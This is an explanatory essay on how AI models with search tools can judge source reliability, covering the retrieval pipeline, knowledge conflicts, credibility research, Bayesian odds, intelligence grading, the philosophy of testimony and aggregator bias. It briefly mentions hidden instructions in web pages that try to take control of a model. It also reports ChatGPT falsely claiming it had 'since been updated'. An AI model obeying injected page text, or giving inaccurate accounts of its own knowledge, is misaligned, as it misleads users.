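# Judging whether the sources behind an AI system's tools can be trusted

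## How a claim reaches a language model through a tool

A language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how its input continues. Without help, it relies on information from the documents its developer trained it on. This information is the model's memory, which researchers also call parametric knowledge, and it ends at a cutoff date. Developers connect models to tools so that they can answer questions about later events or do sums they would otherwise get wrong. Tools are external programs such as a search engine, a news feed, a calculator, a code runner or a second language model. Whatever a tool returns to the model is a tool output.

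Most tool outputs contain claims that somebody else made. The source of a claim is the person, publisher or dataset it comes from, not the tool that delivered it. If an assistant finds a Reuters report through Bing, Reuters is the source and Bing is the tool, and either can introduce an error. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's input before the model answers. Sometimes the fetched text contradicts what the model learned in training, or two fetched texts contradict each other. Researchers call both cases knowledge conflicts. The answer then depends on which claim the model uses, and the user may never learn of the conflict.

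### From question to cited answer

Google uses the question "Who won the euro 2024?", about that summer's European football championship, to explain web search in its Gemini models to developers. Several steps separate the question from an answer with a linked source, and a claim can become distorted at any of them.

The model first either answers or requests a search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer guide to search in the Claude models, the models search for recent events, current prices and facts that may have changed, but not for settled facts or mathematics. A model that skips a needed search answers from memory, which may be out of date. A needless search can also do harm, because with any tool call the model may pick the wrong tool, phrase its input badly or misuse the result. Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners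 with Execution Feedback*, trained one version of Alpaca, a small model of that year, never to call a tool and another always to call one. Always calling a calculator raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 44.0% to 68.6%, but always calling a separate question-answering model lowered accuracy on a test of simple facts from 53.1% to 41.7%.

Next the model writes a query. Gemini turns the football question into "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", which keeps its full meaning. With harder questions, the model has more choice about what to search for. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotechnology researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the first results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The first query adds a year that the researcher never mentioned, and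 the second narrows the field to one compound. Details saved from earlier conversations can also shape the query, so a vegan who asks for restaurants nearby gets a search for vegan ones. This is useful for finding a restaurant, but it could also give two users different evidence when they ask the same question about a disputed news story.

The search engine looks up the query in an index, a catalogue of pages its crawler has visited. However good a page is, it cannot appear in the results if the crawler has not reached it or its owner blocks the crawler. ChatGPT also sends queries to outside search companies, including Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's guide for business and university customers. One answer may therefore draw on several indexes, each missing different pages.

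The search engine puts a few matches at the top, and the model reads little beyond them. OpenAI says its ranking uses several factors meant to favour relevant and reliable pages, but it does not list them. Developers who build on Claude can also restrict results to permitted sites or exclude specific ones. Before the model reads any sources, rankings and site lists like these have already determined which ones it can evaluate.

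Software then shortens the pages. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test set from real Google results and found that the short snippets under each result often leave out context that a reader needs. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. In the full articles, each year belonged to a different event, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car, so the articles did not disagree. The researchers therefore downloaded the full pages, divided each into overlapping stretches of 512 tokens (word fragments), and kept the stretch whose numerical representation best matched that of the query. This is better than a snippet, but the stretch can still leave out a qualification that appears later on the page.

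The surviving text enters the model's input with a few labels. For Claude, these include the page's address, title and age, which Anthropic defines as when the site was last updated. A sentence on the page may be years older than that date, so an old figure can look current. In newer versions of the tool, Claude also writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they reach its input. This saves money, but anything the filter wrongly discards is missing when Claude writes its answer.

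In the last step, the model writes its answer. In Google's example, Gemini writes one sentence saying that Spain beat England 2–1, which the software links to an Al Jazeera page, and another saying that this was Spain's record fourth title, which it links to a page from UEFA, European football's governing body. Such links show readers where to look but do not guarantee that the page supports the sentence. OpenAI warns users that both results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

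Web pages can also contain hidden instructions that try to take control of the model, which is a separate security problem.

### Four faults

The mishaps along this path come down to four faults, and they need different remedies.

The source may be wrong. One page in the set that Cattan and colleagues collected gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. The search engine found the page and reproduced it faithfully, including the false date.

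The tool may select or rank results in a biased way. Even if every result is accurate, the tool can mislead through what it ranks first and what it leaves out.

Third, the tool may garble a reliable source. In the Toyota snippets, a mild case, the cut removed the words that showed what each date referred to. A second model that summarises an article can also garble it by dropping a "not" or an "allegedly".

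Finally, the output may be correct but fail to answer the question because it is out of date or about something else. A search for where peaches come from returned pages on their origin in China, but also a writer's praise for the peaches of one Californian farm. For a question about when the Titanic set sail, which was 10 April 1912, one page correctly gave 11 April as the day the ship anchored off Queenstown in Ireland.

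Comparing an extract with the original page shows whether it is garbled, and often whether it is out of date. If the page itself is false, detecting the error takes a second source with its own evidence. Biased selection isn't visible in any single result, so detecting it requires comparing the results with what the tool left out.

### Two kinds of conflict

*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of how language models use tools, includes an early attempt to sort out what happens when such material disagrees. It distinguishes two kinds of knowledge conflict.

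In one kind of conflict, the tool output contradicts the model's memory, and the survey gives three possible reasons. The memory may be out of date, since developers seldom retrain a model while most tools return live information. The training text may have contained popular misconceptions that contradict a good reference work. The tool output may also be misleading or biased.

Two tools can also contradict each other. Some tools are more authoritative than others on a given subject. For scientific questions, Qin and colleagues would rely on Google Scholar over a less credible service. A tool may also be biased. Their example is a news aggregator, which selects and ranks items from many publishers and may favour sensational headlines over accurate reporting, giving a distorted view of events. Two tools with the same job may also work differently, as when Bing's and Google's translation programs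 translate the same sentence differently.

The list is useful but conflates some distinct things. The survey credits Google Scholar itself with a standing that comes mostly from the journals it indexes, since Google Scholar publishes no research of its own. Two different translations may both be correct, so a difference between them isn't necessarily an error. The aggregator example is an illustration, and the survey offers no data for it. The survey does identify a weakness in the work of its time. Researchers had begun to train models to rely more on retrieved text, but they assumed that the text came from a single reliable source.

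The paper proposes that a model should first detect and flag conflicts between its sources, then check the sources and choose the reliable ones, and finally explain which source it used and how that source entered the answer.

### Thirteen or fourteen titles

Qin and colleagues illustrated the problem with two small trials of the 23 March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it how many times Real Madrid had won the Champions League, the main competition for European football clubs.

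In the first trial, ChatGPT answered 13 from memory. The researchers then supplied a Wikipedia extract stating that Real Madrid had beaten Liverpool 1–0 in the 2022 final for a record-extending 14th title. ChatGPT apologised and changed its answer to 14. The new answer was right, and the survey counts this as the model correcting its own belief. But a model that repeated whatever a tool returned would have passed the same test, and later experiments have measured how readily models accept false tool outputs. ChatGPT plausibly attributed the old figure to its September 2021 cutoff, but it wrongly added that it had "since been updated". The new number came from the extract in its input, and an answer that met the survey's third proposal would have named that extract.

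The second trial presented two tool outputs together. Wikipedia again gave 14. The text from Bing said that Real Madrid had reached 17 finals, "including the 2021/22 showpiece in Paris", and won 13. ChatGPT reported that the two sources gave different numbers. It suggested that Wikipedia might be referring to the 2021–22 season and Bing to the club's overall record.

The true figure in March 2023 was 14. Real Madrid's page about its fourteenth title describes how the club beat Liverpool by a single goal in the Paris final. The figure of 13 had been correct before that match. In a preview, Real Madrid (2022) counted 13 trophies from 16 finals, with the seventeenth to come on 28 May. After the match, the tally was 14 from 17. The club had never played 17 finals and won only 13, so Bing's sentence makes sense only if its author wrote it in the weeks before the match, when Real Madrid had reached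 a seventeenth final but not yet played it. This date is an inference, because the survey does not identify the page behind the extract, but few other explanations fit the numbers.

So Bing had passed on a statement that was most likely accurate when it was written but out of date when ChatGPT received it. The proposed reconciliation fails because no club wins 14 titles in a season and both numbers are all-time totals. The two extracts contained enough to settle the matter, since one describes Real Madrid as having reached the Paris final and the other reports that the club won it, so the total including that win cannot be 13. ChatGPT identified the conflict, which is the survey's first step, but did not take the second. It left the user with two numbers and a false reason for thinking that both might be right.

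A page that counts a club's titles goes out of date when the club wins another. Before the 2024 final, UEFA's *Champions League final* (2024) credited Real Madrid with 14 wins in 17 finals "to date". The club then beat Borussia Dortmund, which made it 15 titles from 18 finals, as NBC Sports (2024) reported. A search that returns the older page today gives an outdated number, even though the source is the competition's organiser.

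### From noticing to resolving

Two conversations with a model from March 2023 don't show what current systems can do. But the gap between noticing a conflict and resolving it has persisted in later models, and researchers have measured it. Cattan and colleagues start from the idea that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Annotators with linguistic training read the results for 458 queries, about nine results per query, and sorted each set into one of five types.

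| Type | Example query | Queries | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | 115 | Present the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 62 | Prefer the newest figure |
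| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 5 | Disregard the false source |

In these terms, ChatGPT mistook an outdated number for complementary information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, made similar mistakes. In the 40 unsuitable answers the researchers examined, it often hedged or listed several possible answers when information was outdated, and even when nothing was in dispute.

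The table has twelve stale pages for every false one. The researchers suspect that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results. But they chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the ratio is weak evidence about ordinary searches.

Telling the models the correct type raised the share of suitable answers by an average of 24 percentage points. The gain was only 9 points when the models had to work out the type first. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer systems and used two different models to judge the answers. Both judges rated the answers higher with the correct type, but only one did with a predicted type, so the smaller gain is uncertain.

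Predicting the type is still hard. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest system that Khatri and colleagues tried, was right for 70% of the queries. Removing every publication date made no measurable difference to it or to the 11 other classifiers in the study. The systems seem to recognise old pages from wording such as "former" or "as of". Bing's sentence about Real Madrid would be hard to classify this way, because its mention of the Paris final makes it sound recent.

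In the same study, the researchers took 96 sets of results that had agreed with one another and rewrote one page in each set to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some kind of disagreement in 72% of the altered sets and 25% of the untouched ones. It identified misinformation as the cause in 52% of the altered sets and 3% of the untouched ones. That label applied to the whole set and did not identify which page was false.

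## Reliability, credibility and how far a report should change a belief

A source's reliability is how often its claims on a given kind of subject are true. Its credibility is how believable it seems to whoever is judging it, so the same website can be more credible to one person than to another while its reliability stays the same. Readers seldom know how reliable a source is, so they estimate it from a name, a reputation or the look of a page, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

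Two invented sites give advice on medicines. One has a clean layout and photographs of doctors, but a supplement seller writes it and 40% of its claims are false. The other belongs to a retired pharmacist and has spelling mistakes and two dead links, but only 3% of its claims are false. Many visitors would trust the first site more. Typographical errors and broken links have little to do with whether a dosage is correct, but Fogg (2002) concluded in *Stanford Guidelines for Web Credibility* that they hurt a site's credibility more than most people imagine.

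### Where credibility comes from

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, draw on psychology to describe how people judge computers and websites. They define credibility as believability, which exists in the judge's perception and not in the product or text. Its two main components are trustworthiness (seeming honest and unbiased) and expertise (seeming knowledgeable). They distinguish four kinds of credibility by what the judgement is based on.

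Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives the example of a domain name ending in .org, which can make a website seem more credible. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through a prize, a title such as Professor or a link from another site. In one experiment, people found a technology more credible when researchers labelled it a "specialist" rather than a "generalist", although only the label differed. Surface credibility comes from a quick look, and experienced credibility from dealing with a source over time. A traveller may trust an information kiosk at first and later notice that it lists only the restaurants that pay its owner.

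Experienced credibility is most closely tied to reliability, because the user has seen some of the source's claims turn out true or false. Reputed credibility can also be tied to reliability if the third party has tested the source, as when a consumer magazine checks the accuracy of tax software. But even first-hand experience is an inconsistent guide to reliability. In the studies that Tseng and Fogg reviewed, small computer errors generally damaged credibility disproportionately, yet drivers did not dismiss a car navigation system with error rates as high as 30%.

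A judge can therefore go wrong in two ways. The gullibility error is believing a source that does not deserve belief, and people who know little about a subject are more prone to it. The incredulity error, more common among experts, is rejecting useful information, as a reader does by ignoring the pharmacist's page. Schools and other institutions were already teaching people to avoid gullibility in 1999, but Tseng and Fogg knew of no outside group trying to reduce incredulity.

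### The same article under two names

An older experiment isolated the effect of a source's name. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on questions then in dispute, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher, which varied between students while the text stayed the same. For the submarine article, the name was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students had rated trustworthy in an earlier questionnaire, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

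The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Articles under trusted names moved opinion towards their conclusions in a net 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the same articles under distrusted names. The name made little difference to how well students learned the facts. They answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly for trusted names and 81.5% for distrusted ones. The effect on opinion differed greatly by topic and was largest for the submarine, where the net change was 36.0% under trusted names and zero under distrusted ones. On the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist moved opinion slightly more than *Fortune* magazine.

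The students reasonably gave weight to the names. If Oppenheimer had written the article, his knowledge of physics would have been a reason to believe it. But the names had no connection with the text, and some of the sources did not exist. Of the students who rated the *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine*, 94.7% trusted it. Hovland and Weiss don't identify the invented sources, but this journal was probably one of them, since the well-known journal is the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

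Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% from the students' original opinions. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students remembered much of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with a source they distrusted. The sample was too small to confirm this explanation. If it is right, a summary that repeats a claim without naming the publisher could have the same effect immediately.

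Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran a comparable test on 13 open-weight language models. They built 7,440 pairs of fact tables about fictional people, buildings and products, so that no model could know the right answer from training. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They first measured the probability a model gave each of the two answers when the tables had no named source. Then they attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the probabilities moved.

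All 13 models shifted towards a table that had a source over one that didn't. When both tables had sources, government agencies had the most influence overall, followed by newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. This ranking corresponds to presumed credibility. To test reputed credibility, the researchers added newspaper circulation figures and follower counts. All the models tended to favour the more popular source.

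The sources were fictional and had no record of true or false claims, so the experiment measured credibility without reliability. Some of the preferences are sensible, such as trusting a civil registry over a stranger on social media for a date of birth. Popularity is a weaker reason to prefer a source, since a publisher can gain readers without being accurate.

### The arithmetic of one report

Knowing that a source is fairly reliable doesn't settle how far one of its reports should change a belief. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is therefore odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is:

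odds after the report = odds before the report × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real events that the source reports. The false-alarm rate is how often it reports an event when none has happened. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the report is as evidence.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister has resigned, and Source A reports that she has. Source A reports 90% of real resignations, and when there has been no resignation, it falsely reports one 1% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 90 (90% divided by 1%), which raises the odds from 1:9 to 90:9, a probability of about 91%. If the report had come from Source B instead, which also reports 90% of real resignations but falsely reports one 30% of the time, the ratio would be only 3. The odds would then be 3:9, a probability of 25%.

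Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 such situations, 100 ministers have resigned and 900 have not. Each source correctly reports 90 resignations. Source A adds 9 false reports and Source B adds 270, so 90 of A's 99 reports are true, but only 90 of B's 360.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate, because halving the false-alarm rate strengthens a report as much as doubling the hit rate. In practice, the false-alarm rate often has more room to improve. If Source B caught every resignation but still invented them as often as before, its report would raise the probability to only 27%. If it kept its hit rate and halved its false alarms, its report would raise the probability to 40%. A third source shows that a cautious publisher's reports can be just as good.

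| Source | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| C | 45% | 0.5% | 90 | 91% | 5.8% |

Source C misses more than half of all resignations, yet when it does report one, its report is as strong evidence as Source A's. If Source A has published nothing, the minister is very probably still in office, but silence from Source C is much weaker evidence of that.

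These figures assume a single source. A second report raises the further question of whether it has an origin of its own.

The starting probability matters too. If it had been 1%, the same report from Source A would have raised it to only 48%. So a source's reliability, the share of its reports that are true, depends partly on how common the reported events are. A publisher that announced every morning that the minister was still in office would be right almost every day, but its reports would be nearly worthless as evidence.

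David Hume made a similar comparison, without the algebra, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. With Source B, the chance that the minister has stayed and the source has invented the story is 27%, three times the 9% chance that she has gone and the source has reported it. Hume's rule and the odds both favour rejecting the report. Hume combined evidence more crudely, though, by subtracting the smaller number of past experiences from the larger.

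Hume also discussed an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. The accounts were true, but Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly". A low starting probability can lead a careful judge to reject a true report, and the remedy is stronger testimony. A language model can be in a similar position when a tool reports something that happened after the model's training ended.

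### One source, several reliabilities

Even one person's reliability varies by subject, so a single score for each publisher would be easier to apply but would hide such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example that most people describe their own taste in music accurately but are less dependable about politics. It credits the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker with pressing the point. Hume, too, tied trust to how well a particular kind of report had matched a particular kind of fact in the past.

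The type of claim also matters. When a state news agency reports that its government has announced a cut in fuel tax, the government almost certainly did announce it. The agency's reports of victories in war are less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that it reports 95% of its army's real captures of towns and also claims the capture of half the towns the army fails to take. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so a report raises a 50% chance that a town was captured to only 66%. The same agency's admission of a defeat may be strong evidence, though. If it reports one in five real retreats, and reports a retreat 0.5% of the time when there was none, the ratio is 40, and a report raises a 20% chance of a retreat to 91%.

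An average reliability score hides these differences. If 90% of the agency's stories are routine announcements, of which 99% are true, and the rest are war stories, of which half are true, then its overall reliability is 94%. A system that applied that score to a report of a captured town would be badly overconfident. A claim's wording can also change its category. "The ministry said that the army had taken the town" may be true even if the army has taken nothing, so an extract that drops the first four words turns a reliable statement into an unreliable one.

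Reliability also changes over time, and a source with a long record can keep a high average for years after it declines. For instance, a newspaper might be sold to an owner who dismisses the foreign correspondents. If 950 of its last 1,000 claims before the sale were true, but only 30 of the 50 since, its combined record is 93%, while its current performance is 60%.

Keeping a separate score for every subject, type of claim and period means that each score rests on fewer cases. Fifty claims since the sale may include only two about the war, which is too few to estimate a rate. A judge then has to draw on the record of similar publishers, or of the same publisher on related subjects. This is close to what Tseng and Fogg call presumed credibility. It can be the best available estimate rather than a prejudice, provided that the assumptions come from real records and the judge revises them as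 evidence about the particular source comes in.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long used a scheme that rates a source separately from its latest claim. John Godfrey reportedly devised it as director of British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War, and NATO members still use it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

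| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The analyst assigns each grade independently, so that a famous name does not make a doubtful claim seem more credible, as names did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. If several independent witnesses confirm a story from an informant with a history of fabrication, the report would be graded E1. A trusted source may occasionally be wrong or out of date. UEFA's page from before the 2024 Champions League final, which credits Real Madrid with 14 titles, would get an A for the source but a 5 for the information if read as a statement about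 today, because newer reports contradict it.

The letter F means that the analyst has no basis for judging the source, whereas an E source has a bad record. F is therefore not a worse grade than E, and a single scale from good to bad would blur that difference.

The two grades resemble parts of the odds calculation. The letter summarises the source's record, which bears on the likelihood ratio. The number reflects how plausible the claim is in itself and what other evidence supports it. The scheme has no formula for combining them, but the analyst must do so at some point, because the source's record may be most of the evidence if nobody else has reported the event. The letter also doesn't separate missed events from invented ones, so two sources with the same grade could have quite different false-alarm rates.

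### What one may believe on a stranger's word

Many pages that a search engine returns come from publishers whose record the reader doesn't know, so they would get an F. Philosophers have long disputed what a person may believe on a stranger's word. They use "testimony" to mean any telling, not only what a witness says in court. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most of them agree that people gain knowledge this way, but disagree about how and when.

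Reductionists hold that people may believe what a speaker tells them only if they have positive grounds for thinking the speaker reliable and no unanswered reason for doubt. On this view, those grounds must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them without such grounds, as long as they have no unanswered reason for doubt.

Hume argued that people need positive grounds for trusting testimony. In his view, people learn which things go together only by experience, and nothing in the nature of testimony guarantees that it matches the facts. Trust in testimony must therefore come from having observed that people usually tell the truth, and it should be weaker where their reports have proved less dependable.

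The main objection is that nobody has made enough observations. C. A. J. Coady pressed it in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992). A person who tries to check one speaker usually relies on another, and then has to check the second. Most people have confirmed for themselves only a small part of what they believe about history, medicine or biology. Hume himself runs into this difficulty when he writes that no one has ever observed a dead man return to life "in any age or country", because he could know what people in other ages and countries had observed only from their testimony.

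The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out several reductionist answers. James Van Cleve argues that the proportion of beliefs a person has checked matters less than how the checks turned out. He has found beer in the fridge and a restroom down the hall thousands of times after someone told him where to look. Tomoji Shogenji adds that people rely on testimony in most of their plans, so every plan that works out gives testimony a little more support, even if nobody set out to test it. Both replies are stronger for everyday matters than for remote ones, such as a stranger's claims about a war.

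Fricker avoids much of the problem by requiring only that a hearer have grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject and occasion, not evidence that people in general tell the truth. Her critics reply that even this requirement is too strong. A traveller in an unfamiliar country seems entitled to believe a passer-by who says the hotel is three blocks away, despite knowing almost nothing about the person. Some critics also cite psychological evidence that people are poor at detecting false testimony. Tim Kenyon answers the traveller example by noting that the situation provides evidence even when the speaker is unknown.

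The odds calculation supports Kenyon. Suppose that the hotel could be in any of 20 places and that passers-by give the right one 80% of the time. A mistaken passer-by could name any of 19 wrong places, so the chance of hearing this answer if it is wrong is only about 1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 76, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The traveller can believe the directions without knowing the speaker, but only by assuming how often passers-by are right, and that assumption is a positive ground of the kind reductionists require.

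Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, based the case for default trust on childhood. He argued in 1764 that children begin by believing nearly everything and become more careful with experience. If people learned to trust from experience, trust would be weakest in small children and would grow with age. Reid concluded that trust is innate, that it is matched by a natural disposition to tell the truth, and that people may rely on it much as they rely on their senses. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates this as a rule to accept others' assertions, with exceptions that each person learns while growing up.

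Reid's observation is a problem for reductionists because a three-year-old has had no chance to build up a record of her parents' accuracy. Fricker's solution is not to require young children to have grounds for their trust. Van Cleve instead accepts that children's trust is useful but not yet justified in the sense that matters for knowledge. Both allow that trust begins as instinct, but deny that instinct is enough to justify an adult's trust.

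Coady and Tyler Burge offer arguments that don't depend on how children develop. Coady argues that hearers could not interpret what others say without assuming that it is mostly true. Someone learning a language could hardly work out the word for "rain" if speakers used it at random. He therefore treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, alongside perception and memory. Shogenji uses the same argument to support reductionism. If successful interpretation shows that speakers are mostly truthful, then the experience of learning to understand them is itself evidence of their truthfulness.

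Burge argued in 1993 that a person has some entitlement to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, even before any experience of the speaker. He grants that people need their senses to receive testimony, but hearing a statement only makes belief possible and does not justify it. Similarly, a person needs eyesight to follow a written mathematical proof, but eyesight does not justify belief in the theorem.

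Critics object that default trust makes people gullible. In Fricker's example, a reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, yet it seems irresponsible to believe the post on that basis alone. Jennifer Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence against the story, but also no reason to think that the aliens use the words as people do or mean them seriously.

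Some defenders of default trust don't share these intuitions, and regard excessive suspicion as a fault too. Fricker had argued that hearers must monitor speakers for signs of unreliability, and that defenders of default trust could not consistently require this. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson accept the requirement but argue that it is compatible with trusting by default. This leaves the two sides close, and the Internet Encyclopedia suggests that the remaining disagreement may be largely about labels.

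They still differ over a source that shows no warning signs and has no record. If the minister's resignation has a starting probability of 10%, a report makes it more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio is above 9. To believe the anonymous blogger, a reader must therefore assume that such bloggers are more than nine times as likely to report a resignation when it has happened as when it has not. Under default trust, the reader could believe the blogger without any evidence for that figure, unless the low starting probability itself counts as a reason for doubt.

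For web pages that a tool has fetched, it is safer to require positive grounds for trust. Reid's argument relies on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and there is little reason to expect truthfulness from someone writing a page to sell a product or attract clicks. The track record of similar pages on similar questions can provide enough grounds, just as it does for directions to a hotel, so there is no need to investigate every publisher from scratch.

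## How a news aggregator can mislead with accurate headlines

A publisher's track record helps a model judge a single report, but a news aggregator returns a list of reports. Even if every publisher on the list is reliable and every headline is true, the list can mislead a reader about how things are in general.

### Sensationalism, slant, selection bias and falsehood

Suppose inspectors find a crack in a roof beam at a public swimming pool and the council closes it for a month. The headline "Pool roof collapses" would be false, because the roof is still up. "Terrifying crack found above children's pool" is accurate but sensational, because its wording stirs up more emotion than the facts warrant. "Council that cut repair budget closes pool" may also be accurate, but it has a slant, meaning that its choice of facts and words favours one side of a dispute. Even if every headline is accurate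 and neutral, the list as a whole can have selection bias. If a feed carries every pool closure and leaves out the pools that stay open, readers may conclude that public pools are falling apart.

These problems often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. The survey by Qin and colleagues contrasted sensational headlines with accurate reporting, but a headline can be both sensational and accurate. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish-language news, notes that some researchers treat sensationalism as a synonym for clickbait, a style of headline meant to attract attention rather than inform. One of its counterexamples is a headline phrased as a question about what was in the letter with which Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, submitted his "forced resignation". The subject is serious and the wording is calm, but a model that receives only the headline doesn't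 get the letter's contents.

### From 5% of events to 51% of headlines

An aggregator that earns money from readers' attention has a reason to rank stories by how likely readers are to click on them, which its software estimates from past behaviour. Companies seldom publish their ranking formulas, but *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) cites an internal leak, which Google confirmed as authentic, suggesting that Google's search engine takes user engagement into account. Ranking by clicks can distort the news even if the software isn't designed to favour any topic, such as politics or crime, because topics that attract clicks will take up a larger share of the list than they do of actual events.

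Suppose 1,000 events happen in a region in one day, and 50 of them are violent. The feed shows 40% of the violent events and 2% of the rest, because few of the others attract enough clicks to be included. That gives 20 violent items and 19 others, so 51% of the feed is violent, compared with 5% of events.

The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds in the feed = odds among events × (selection rate for violent events ÷ selection rate for other events)

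The odds that an event is violent are 1 to 19. The feed is 20 times as likely to show a violent event as a nonviolent one, so the odds in the feed are 20 to 19. This calculation has the same form as the rule for updating on a single report, with selection rates in place of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Reading more of the same feed doesn't help. Ten days of it would contain about 200 violent items out of 390, which is still 51%. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but this error comes from how items are selected for the feed.

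A model that relied on this feed would therefore badly overestimate how common violence is. It could also get the trend wrong. Suppose that a year later there are only 40 violent events a day, but readers have become more interested in crime stories and the feed now shows 60% of those events. It would contain 24 violent items and still about 19 others. Violence has fallen by a fifth, but both the number and the share of violent items in the feed have risen. Comparisons between places would be misleading too if the feed covers one city's crimes more fully than another's.

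The feed is still good evidence about individual events. If it carries a reliable newspaper's report of a robbery, the robbery almost certainly happened, however the item got there. The feed also gives a minimum count, since true reports of 20 different violent events mean at least 20 happened. But it leaves out 60% of violent events and 98% of the others, so a model can't conclude that an event didn't happen just because it isn't in the feed.

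### What readers click on

The selection rates above are invented. The best experimental evidence on what attracts clicks comes from Upworthy, a website famous for its headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and its software randomly chose which one each visitor saw. An early success from before the archive of these experiments shows how much an editor can change a headline without saying anything false. *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a study of headline styles, reports that Upworthy's founders retitled a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video attracted 17 million views.

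*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the archive to measure how negative words affect clicks. The analysis covered 12,448 experiments that varied the headline, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. On average, visitors clicked 1.39% of the time. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would add about three clicks to the average of 139 per 10,000 views.

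The competing headlines all led to the same story, so the experiments isolate the effect of wording. They show that an editor who wants clicks has a reason to write more negative headlines, but not that readers prefer violent events to peaceful ones. A separate comparison of topics is more relevant to how stories are selected. Stories about entertainment and people got more clicks than stories about government and the economy. Upworthy did not assign topics at random, though, so other differences between the stories may explain some of this.

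An effect of 2.3% is small, but a ranking can magnify it. If two headlines are otherwise equally attractive and the software shows only the better performer, all readers will see the more negative one. In practice, headlines differ in many other ways, and click rates in the experiments ranged from zero to almost 15%, so negative wording would be only one influence on such a ranking.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that people may share frightening or angry stories for social reasons that don't apply when they read in private. Different aggregators may count different things, so a feed that ranks by shares could be skewed differently from one that ranks by clicks.

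Outside researchers noticed that some headlines in the archive had received suspiciously uneven numbers of views. Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the data, traced the likely cause to a cache, a store of ready-made pages that Upworthy used to handle heavy traffic. The cache probably served everyone one version of a page for a while and then switched to another, so visitors were not randomly assigned to headlines. The problem may have affected 7,004 tests between June 2013 and January 2014, or 22% of the archive. Robertson's team repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. However, the data come from one website between 2013 and 2015, and its click rates fell over that period, perhaps because readers tired of the style.

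### What audits of aggregators found

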